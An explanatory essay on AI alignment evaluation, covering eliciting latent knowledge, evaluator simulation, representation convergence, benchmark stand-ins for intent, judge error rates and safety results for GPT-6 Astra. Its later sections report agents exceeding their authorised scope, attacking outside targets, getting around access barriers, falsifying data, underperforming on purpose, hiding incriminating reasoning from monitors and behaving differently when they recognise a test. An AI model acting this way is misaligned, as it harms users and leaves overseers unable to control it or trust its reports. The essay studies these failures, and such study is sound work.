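Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes. They call a system robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective however conditions change. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. The second covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable systems over others may produce one that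 simulates the evaluator.

For example, an engineer might label snippets of code as correct or incorrect without error. The labels fit both "is this code correct?" and "would this engineer call it correct?", but the two questions have different answers when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorems are less discouraging than the paper's title. The first describes a system that does as well as possible under every change of conditions. No real system does, and real systems may or may not come close. The second shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how often. It also applies only to training methods that don't favor some equally capable systems over others, whereas neural networks learn some rules more easily than others. It therefore matters which of the two methods is easier for a network to learn, or whether developers can make the honest one easier.

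### Making honesty the easier thing to learn

Christiano reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect sufficiently capable models to generalise in the intended way. A system already has a model of the world, so reporting it honestly may be the natural thing to learn. Apart from errors in the labels, he doubts this mainly because a system whose task involves people already has to predict them. It can reuse that ability to predict what they would say, whereas translating its own concepts into human language may require something new. This worry applies directly to language models, which spend most of their training predicting what people write.

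Developers could try to collect examples that separate the two methods. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that other people would miss, and supply the correct answers. This would catch a reporter that imitates a typical observer. But a better simulator could check for every trick that a person might think of, and so match all the operator's answers. It would fail only on tricks that no human concept covers, and no human operator could provide examples of those. For instance, the vault's AI system might use an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

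They also consider adding a preference to the training process, so that it favours the direct translator when both methods fit the examples. For each preference, they can describe a case where training still favours the simulator.

| Preferred reporter | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator could win |
|---|---|---|
| A simple one | The translator needs only definitions of human concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The translation gets longer as the system's model grows, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
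| One that uses little computation | The translator can look up what the system has already worked out | Imitating people's inferences may be cheaper than searching a huge model |
| One that relies on early stages of the system's calculations | The system works out the theft before it works out the footage | The system may know that people will be fooled before it knows whether the theft will happen |
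| One that works with few different prediction models | The translator depends on the details of one model, while the simulator needs only the footage | The simulator can check for the expected model and give nonsense answers with any other |
| One that is consistent across similar cases | The simulator reports tampering when it shows and denies it in a nearly identical case when it doesn't | The simulator can also work out which answers would look consistent |

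Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the prediction model's state changes. But a simulator could also vary its answers, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

These cases are all constructed. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, because they want a method that keeps working as systems become much more capable than people. Someone who only needs a method for next year's models could reasonably accept one that fails this test. The cases show that a preference for simplicity isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show whether it would usually be enough. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how much of the difficulty comes from mismatched ontologies, and thought it could be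 half of what remained, or a twentieth.

### Using people's sense of what is plausible

Imitative generalisation uses people's judgments to choose the rule, rather than relying on a network to extend the examples as people would. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains Christiano's idea with dog breeds. The people labelling the pictures don't know the breeds. They have a labelled set in which every husky stands on snow, and they want to label a new set in which some huskies are on grass. A network may learn "lots of white pixels at the bottom means husky", which fits the labelled pictures perfectly.

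Let z be a text that explains how to label the pictures, x a picture and y its label. The method searches for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the text before seeing any labels. P(y | x, z) is the probability people give to the correct label for a picture after reading the text, and the sum runs over the labelled pictures. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another mentions the white pixels. If both lead people to the same labels, the sums are equal and the scores differ only in the first term. If someone finds the description of the dog 1,000 times more plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

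People then use the winning text to label some of the new pictures, and a model learns from their labels. Separate models learn to imitate people's judgments of plausibility and probability, since nobody could rate every candidate text. Each model only has to imitate people on the kind of case it was trained on. People who have read the text make the step from snow to grass, where a network might go wrong.

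If this worked for harder subjects, people could answer questions roughly as they would if they had learned from all the data the model had. They could then judge a plan using knowledge that would otherwise have stayed inside the model. *Imitative Generalisation* describes the method as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm, however, and explains several obstacles:

- Searching through long texts is hard, because the usual training methods rely on making small numerical adjustments.
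- A text containing everything a capable model knows might take a person far too long to read. Other AI systems might help by finding the relevant parts.
- Some knowledge is hard to put into words. A blind person could in principle label photographs by following written instructions about each pixel, but the instructions would be enormous. People may be in much the same position when it comes to how proteins fold.

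A neural network could replace the text, with notes on what its parts do, such as "this unit detects dog ears". People could then use the ear detector without understanding it, but someone has to check that the notes are right. Labelling a snow detector "husky detector" fits the training pictures just as well as the correct label. The only protection against this mistake is that people may find it odd for a husky detector to ignore ears, tails and fur.

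Even if all this worked, the method could fail because the model's concepts differ from the person's. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best predictive model may not contain anything corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the footage perfectly and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond. They might examine the model and recognise which parts correspond to familiar objects, but nobody has described a procedure that would do this for every model.

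A more reassuring reply is that people don't need to understand every event a system represents, because an event they can't describe usually matters to them only through effects they can describe. If microscopic machines made people ill, a person with no concept of such machines would still care about the illness. An honest system would only have to report the illness, provided it had worked out that the machines would cause it.

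### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if different learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because some concepts summarise the world so efficiently that almost any good learner will find them. For example, a tree affects what you see from every side, what you feel when you walk into it and where its shadow falls, so many kinds of evidence lead to the concept of a tree.

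Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when concepts are guaranteed to translate between two ideal learners that make identical predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They give conditions under which one learner's variables must be functions of the other's, which makes translation possible, and show that the result survives if the conditions hold only approximately. They also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee translation. So two systems can agree on every prediction and still have concepts that don't translate.

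Whether real systems converge is partly an empirical question. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, at each of its layers. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model learned from pictures and the other from text.

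Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which raises some similarity scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a larger model gets more chances at a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the pictures no longer went with their texts, and recalculated the scores many times. They counted only similarity above a threshold, τ, that shuffled data seldom reaches:

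calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the original score s is below τ.

If a pair of models scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

They compared 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model on 1,024 pictures with matching texts. Before the correction, similarity rose with the language model's capability on every kind of measure. After it, the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, both of which compare the overall arrangement of the items. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. More capable language models therefore seem to be closer to vision models in which items they place near each other, but there is much less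 evidence that they are closer in the overall arrangement or the distances between items.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global similarity. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that studies reach different conclusions because they use different criteria for a match, and that a model's training procedure and objective affect which criteria it reliably meets.

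Agreement about which things are similar is encouraging for someone giving instructions, but it doesn't establish a shared concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that two models represent the same thing. Two models that both recognised huskies by the snow could agree closely with each other and still be wrong about huskies. Gröger and colleagues also compared models with each other, using language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their results don't show how closely newer models match people, or what happens in rare cases like the closed bank account.

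"Follow instructions as intended" may not be a natural concept, even if "tree" is. It is complicated to learn because it depends on who is speaking, what they take for granted and what they would object to, and because people disagree about it in hard cases. But, as Carlsmith argues about honesty, a language model may learn much of the concept from human writing before anyone trains it to follow instructions.

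But a model can also learn nearby concepts from human writing, such as "what this person would believe" and "what this person would approve of", and these are probably simpler. If learners converge on natural concepts, they will find the human simulator's concept as well as the honest translator's. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore gives some reason to think that a model can represent what a person means, but rather less reason to think that training will make the model act on that representation instead of a nearby one.

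### Getting a model to report what it knows

Some evidence suggests that models contain usable knowledge that their answers don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites two findings from 2022. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and larger models do this better. Researchers have also found, without using labels, directions in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. Both findings concern statements that people could check, so a direction that appears to track truth might equally be tracking what people believe.

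*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to use this knowledge. During training, the model learns what different evaluators would accept, from poor ones to good ones. People who use the model then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will extend the pattern beyond the best evaluator in its training data. But every training example comes from a real evaluator, so the model might extend the pattern only as far as an unusually careful person looking at the same misleading footage.

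To test any such method, researchers need cases where they already know what the model is concealing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored language models. One of its datasets begins with replies from a model whose instructions led it to deceive users. A second model, which can see those instructions, rewrites each reply to admit them. The honest version is easy to write because the secret is already in plain English. A method that does well on secrets like this could help with a model that conceals something people can describe, but it might still fail when the model's knowledge has no ready description in human terms. Friedl and colleagues leave that case out of their theorems and ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the system's model of the world.

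## How can a match be measured when the intention cannot be seen?

To measure how often a rent chatbot does what its customers mean, evaluators have to compare its payments with a stand-in for the customers' intentions, which they can't see. The stand-in might be a list of written requirements or the customer's own reaction. The same payment can pass with one stand-in and fail with another.

| Stand-in | The rent payment passes if | What it can miss |
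|---|---|---|
| Constraints that a program can check | The amount and the payee are right | Requirements that are hard to turn into code |
| Requirements from the test's author | It satisfies everything on the author's list | Whatever the author forgot or thought too obvious to write |
| A third-party rater | A stranger who reads the conversation thinks it looks right | Facts that only the customer knows |
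| The user | The customer doesn't complain | Mistakes the customer hasn't noticed |
| A simulated user | A language model playing the customer is satisfied | Ways in which real customers differ from the simulation |
| An automated judge | A language model grades it as correct | Whatever the judge itself misreads |

### Constraints that a program can check

Common tests of instruction-following use constraints that a short program can check. IFEval, from 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three of these constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) counts 25 types of constraint in IFEval, such as length, capitalisation and output format, and 58 in IFBench, a harder successor.

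The checks take little compute and always give the same result on the same text. But a model can learn the particular constraints without getting better at following instructions in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. It also acknowledges that many of the constraints real users set are not easy to verify, and that its own constraints can seem contrived.

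Neither benchmark scores whether the reply does the main task. A chatbot told to explain a late fee in exactly three paragraphs, without commas, could write three comma-free paragraphs about the weather and get full marks. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found that using this kind of score as a training reward often led models to satisfy the constraints but do the task worse.

One benchmark tests how well a model drafts a document. In one task, on the Ice Hockey World Championships, a section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. A program counts how often the word appears, and a language model judges the content. Content makes up most of the score, so a neatly formatted document with nothing about ice hockey scores close to zero.

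Scores also depend on whether constraints apply to one section or the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section of an outline, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document, even though the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints. IFEval and IFBench use only constraints on the whole reply, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well a model follows a detailed brief.

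### What the author wanted and what the tests check

Programming looks like an easier case, because people can run the code and see what it does. Coding benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the submitted code passes a fixed set of tests. These tests are the author's attempt to turn what they wanted into something a computer can check, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, measured how much they leave out. They describe the problem with three sets of behaviour:

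B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

B(T) is what the tests check, B(P) is what the prompt requires, and B(G) is everything the author's reference solution does, including choices the prompt leaves open. Code that passes the tests can still violate any requirement in B(P) that is not in B(T).

To find such violations, a language-model agent reads the prompt and a submission that passed. It lists the requirements and writes a new test for each one the submission seems to break. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. If the submission fails the test, a second agent checks whether the prompt required the behaviour.

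Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks. They rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. About 80% of the rejections came from one benchmark, DeepSWE. They rejected about 19% of passing submissions on the other four combined. The lowest rejection rate was 7.6%, on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks professional developers had screened.

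In one rejected submission, the task was to make the music software Navidrome keep track of the image files for each album. The prompt explicitly required a new database column to store them. GPT-5.6 Sol never created the column, but the submission passed because the only graded test checked whether the program could find a file called cover.jpg. In another rejected submission, the code had to count the records it failed to delete, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the number 1 instead of counting them. The official test contained one such record. Yao and colleagues don't conclude that the model was cheating, since the example in the prompt also had one failure.

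A prompt's author may also intend something that no reader could work out from the prompt. It would be unfair to reject a submission for missing this, but nobody can directly observe what a reader could have inferred, so Yao and colleagues use the models as readers. If the prompt states a requirement, every submission that breaks it fails. If the requirement is only implied, they check how many models miss it. When more than half do, they treat the prompt as underspecified and don't count the omission against the submission. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts were underspecified. One of them did not specify what a scrolling setting should report when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 audited submissions followed one sensible reading, and the reference solution followed the other.

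Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can count a failure shared by most models as an ambiguity in the prompt. Models may recognise a requirement but skip it because tests give no credit for it, or they may all misread it in the same way. If most banking chatbots overdrew their customers' accounts, the rule would class "no overdrafts" as ambiguous and attribute the failure to customers not mentioning it. Human readers would be a better check on what a prompt implies.

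The audit also looks only at submissions that passed, so it can lower a model's score but can't restore marks lost to unfair tests. Its verdicts also depend on how it applies its new tests. A cheaper version uses tests written for one submission to judge others as well. The full audit agreed with only 49.2% of that version's rejections, and Yao and colleagues think the disagreement is mainly due to underspecified prompts.

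### Raters, users and simulated users

Unlike a word count, a human rater can consider the purpose of a request. But raters often disagree, as two experts did about the causes of failures in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions. Sometimes they can't decide at all. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers examined code that behaved differently from a reference solution. The reviewers confirmed that 28.6% of the submissions were wrong but couldn't tell whether most of the submissions were right or wrong.

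High agreement between readers wouldn't establish what the person meant either. Two strangers reading "pay my rent" might both assume that the customer wanted to pay from the current account, and both be wrong. Their agreement would show that the request has an obvious reading, but not that this customer intended it.

Users know best what they meant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's new flagship model, includes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI checks whether the new model repeats the error or makes others. This is a good way to check whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes, but it leaves out convincing mistakes that no user spotted. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these conversations will be much higher than in ordinary use.

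Simulated users let evaluators test long conversations without waiting for real ones. OpenAI uses them for conversations about mental health. The simulated person responds to what the model has said, so the test can show an exchange going wrong gradually, which a fixed transcript can't. But the scores are the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so they don't measure how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. A simulated user also has whatever intention its designer gave it, usually complete and in words. Real users may not have fully formed theirs, as in the experiments on preferences that form while people choose. Simulations are therefore best at testing whether a model can recover an intention that is already written down.

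### What an automated judge's flags are worth

Language models now do much of the grading, because people can't read millions of outputs. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma-4-31b, with human annotations and reported an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

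A judge with 73% precision and 73% recall would score 0.73, and so would one with about 90% precision and 61% recall. The score alone doesn't show that these judges make quite different mistakes.

Even a judge that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's payments fail to match the customer's intention. The judge catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good payments. Out of 10,000 payments:

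- 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are fine, and the judge flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. Counting every flag as a failure gives a failure rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

People can review the 585 flagged payments and discard the false alarms. The ten failures that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the 9,415 payments it passed. Someone checking those by hand would read, on average, more than 900 for each failure found.

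An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

This gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which is 1%. But small errors in the inputs can change the estimate a lot. An evaluator who believes that the judge wrongly flags 4% of good payments, when it actually flags 5%, will estimate a failure rate of about 2.2%. Measuring the judge's error rates also requires comparing its decisions with those of people, who are only a stand-in for the customer.

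### Could the model have done better?

None of these comparisons shows why an output failed. The conditions for intent misalignment in OpenAI's Codex paper suggest that one way to tell inability from failure to follow intent is to count how often a model does obviously worse than it could.

Under one proposal, human labellers receive two guides. One describes a good response, which puts the developer's rules first and what the user wants second. The other lists what the model can and can't do. For example, the model might be able to write in the right language and ask for clarification but be unable to recall obscure facts. Researchers would have to revise this list often as models improve.

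The Codex paper accepts success on a related task as evidence of an ability. Labellers could also count success after a small amount of further training. A change of prompt can reveal an ability too, provided the new prompt doesn't contain information that would help a person. Suppose a banking chatbot keeps overdrawing accounts. Telling it "the rent is due on the 30th" would help a human clerk too, so any improvement may only show that the original request lacked a date. Telling it to act like a careful clerk adds no information about the payment, so if that stops the overdrafts, the chatbot was already able to avoid them.

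Labellers won't always be able to tell whether the chatbot could have done better, so the result should be a range. Suppose they examine 1,000 payments and find 100 that don't match the customer's intention. In 20 cases the chatbot clearly could have done better, in 50 it clearly couldn't, and in 30 they aren't sure. The rate of obvious misalignment is then between 2% and 5%.

The model could also help grade itself. Researchers would train it on a small set of labels to recognise outputs that don't match the user's intention, then count how often it classifies its own outputs as failures. This would catch a chatbot that recognises an unwanted overdraft but causes one anyway. It wouldn't catch everything, because recognising a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one.

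This measure reveals little about harm, since it counts a misspelt name and an emptied bank account as one failure each. It also depends on the model showing what it can do. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing when researchers instructed it to. If a model did this without instructions, labellers would record disregard as inability, and the model would look better aligned than it was.

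### Evaluators reward what they believe happened

Sometimes the person judging an output is wrong about what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, begin with a well-known example in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and people gave it positive feedback. A robot that learns from this feedback learns to look successful, much as the human simulator learns to give the answers a person would believe.

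Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour that the evaluator believed they saw. If we know that the person thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from their approval that they value holding the ball, but not that they value a hand being in front of it.

In their theory, people judge behaviour by its features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Let rᵢ be how much the person values feature i. When they make an observation o, they believe that feature i is present to the extent bᵢ(o), and their feedback is

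feedback(o) = Σ bᵢ(o) · rᵢ.

The value that the behaviour x really has for them depends on the features that are actually present, fᵢ(x):

value(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) · rᵢ.

In the simplest version of the robot example, holding the ball is the only feature. The person believes it is fully present, so b = 1, and gives a score of 10, so their value for holding the ball must be 10. But the hand isn't holding the ball, so f = 0, and the behaviour's actual value to them is 0.

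With several features, the feedback may not determine all the values. Suppose we know which features matter, what the evaluator believes about each observation, and which features every possible behaviour really has. We can then recover the true values if and only if every change to the rᵢ that leaves all the feedback the same also leaves the value of every behaviour the same. If we know nothing about the rᵢ in advance, this holds exactly when the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the feature lists the evaluator believed they saw.

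Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who judges computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person sees four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a vulnerability. They believe that none of the four has one, so their feedback never reflects how they value vulnerabilities. A system trying to infer their values could conclude that they like vulnerabilities, and that conclusion would be consistent with all their feedback.

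Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the person notices, solves the problem. Suppose they score this code −7, and scored the code with the hidden vulnerability 3 because they thought it was valid (these numbers are invented). As the person sees them, the two differ only in the vulnerability, so its value must be −10. The code they scored 3 is therefore really worth −7 to them. The system can learn that the person dislikes vulnerabilities even if they don't notice every one.

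The system does have to know that the person missed a vulnerability. This is demanding, because someone or something else must have found the vulnerability and must also know what the person believed. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to have an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs, but they prove that a more general model will do if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, in the hope that a simple mathematical translation connects those features to the evaluator's. That translation might not exist if the AI model's concepts don't match the person's.

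Prior knowledge can also make up for missing observations. If we know that a person values two features equally but in opposite directions, we can work out one value from the other. But the results are theoretical, and the main ones assume that people can give exact numerical scores that add up feature by feature. Nobody has shown that the method works with real evaluators and complicated behaviour.

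### Did GPT-6 Astra stay within its scope?

These problems affect a large evaluation of OpenAI's coding agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

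According to the system card, OpenAI based this figure on 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models write a new ending, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitor then graded the severity of any misbehaviour. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at this level (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). It flagged neither at level 4, the highest.

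The difference is probably too large to be chance. False alarms can't be common at this severity, since the monitor flagged only about one Sol task in 740. They could make up much more of the total at levels 1 and 2, where the monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's.

A more serious worry is that the monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. OpenAI judged misalignment from the reasoning the models write as they work, and reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's violations, the number of flags would halve even if behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's tests suggest that a model's actions are enough to reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour, so missed violations may not explain the whole difference, though the number of flags alone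 can't rule that out.

OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour to the agent being overeager and reading instructions too permissively, treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper broader permissions than the job needed without asking first. The user hadn't stated a limit, but would probably have said it was obvious.

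The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what happens when the limit becomes more explicit. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the description of the challenge didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI edited the description to prohibit internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. (The attacks harmed nobody, because language models simulated everything that Astra could reach.)

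Misreading could explain most of the fall. The original description did not mention the internet and the connection appeared to work, so Astra may have assumed it was allowed to use it. If so, clearer instructions were the right remedy, and they worked almost every time.

Some details don't fit an innocent misreading very well. In a group of runs that were more likely to go out of scope, Astra always considered the scope in its written reasoning, but then often violated it. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). When it asked, it had evidently noticed that it might need permission. Being allowed to use the internet is also quite different from being allowed to attack other people's software, and a competent security tester would know this without a written rule.

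Astra may therefore have understood the intended scope but given it little weight until somebody spelled it out. This would produce the same two numbers as a misreading. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators could show Astra the original description and ask only whether attacks on outside targets are in scope. If it reliably answered "no" but still attacked in 12% of runs, that would suggest it was disregarding the scope. Evaluators could also ask human security testers whether the description puts the internet in scope. If many said yes, the wording would be more to blame.

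The wording is harder to blame for the two violations under the explicit rule, but with only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.05% and 1.4%.

OpenAI's own tests in simulated workplaces show a similar effect of explicit rules, mainly for the older model, Sol. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when it had access to a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tests to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work. The results suggest that much of Sol's overreach happened because nobody had stated the limits, and that Astra depends less on stated limits but still breaks some of them.

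### Passing a test that the model recognises

Astra's most striking result came on a test that OpenAI built after hundreds of its agents coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in summer 2026. In the test, agents worked on extremely hard security problems and could try to cheat by attacking a planted target outside the task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

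A perfect score still leaves room for failures. Suppose a model shows none in 500 independent runs. The highest failure rate p that would produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.006. So with 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A bank whose chatbot handled 100,000 rent payments a month could have 600 failures a month after a spotless test. It would take about 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

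This calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Even if a model passes a few hundred versions of one scenario, we learn little about how it would do in others. OpenAI makes the same point about its own test, which covers only two planted targets in unusually hard challenges.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, found the perfect score discouraging. According to the news site Transformer, he thinks a fall from a high rate to almost zero on specific behaviours looks like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI covering up particular problems and leaving the underlying drives in place. The improvements varied between tests, which gives his view some support. Misbehaviour disappeared in the test closest to the Hugging Face attack, but serious flags in ordinary coding tasks fell only by half. In another test, agents doing everyday office work met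 barriers such as denied access. Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%.

OpenAI replies that it didn't design training tasks around the planted-target test, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It built the test with barriers after Astra finished training, so improvement on that test is some evidence that Astra learned a more general rule, even if it applies that rule unevenly.

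A different objection is that Astra may behave well because it recognises a test. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but it excludes only the cases where a model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. OpenAI also gave a language model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked it to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

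Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found awareness of testing in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because awareness of testing was so common and the testing lasted only three days. Transformer called the release irresponsible, arguing that OpenAI knew its most important evidence was questionable. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like.

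Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading if the model recognises the test. In AISI's challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it rightly believed that they weren't real, the 60 violations would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then attacked real systems that were out of scope.
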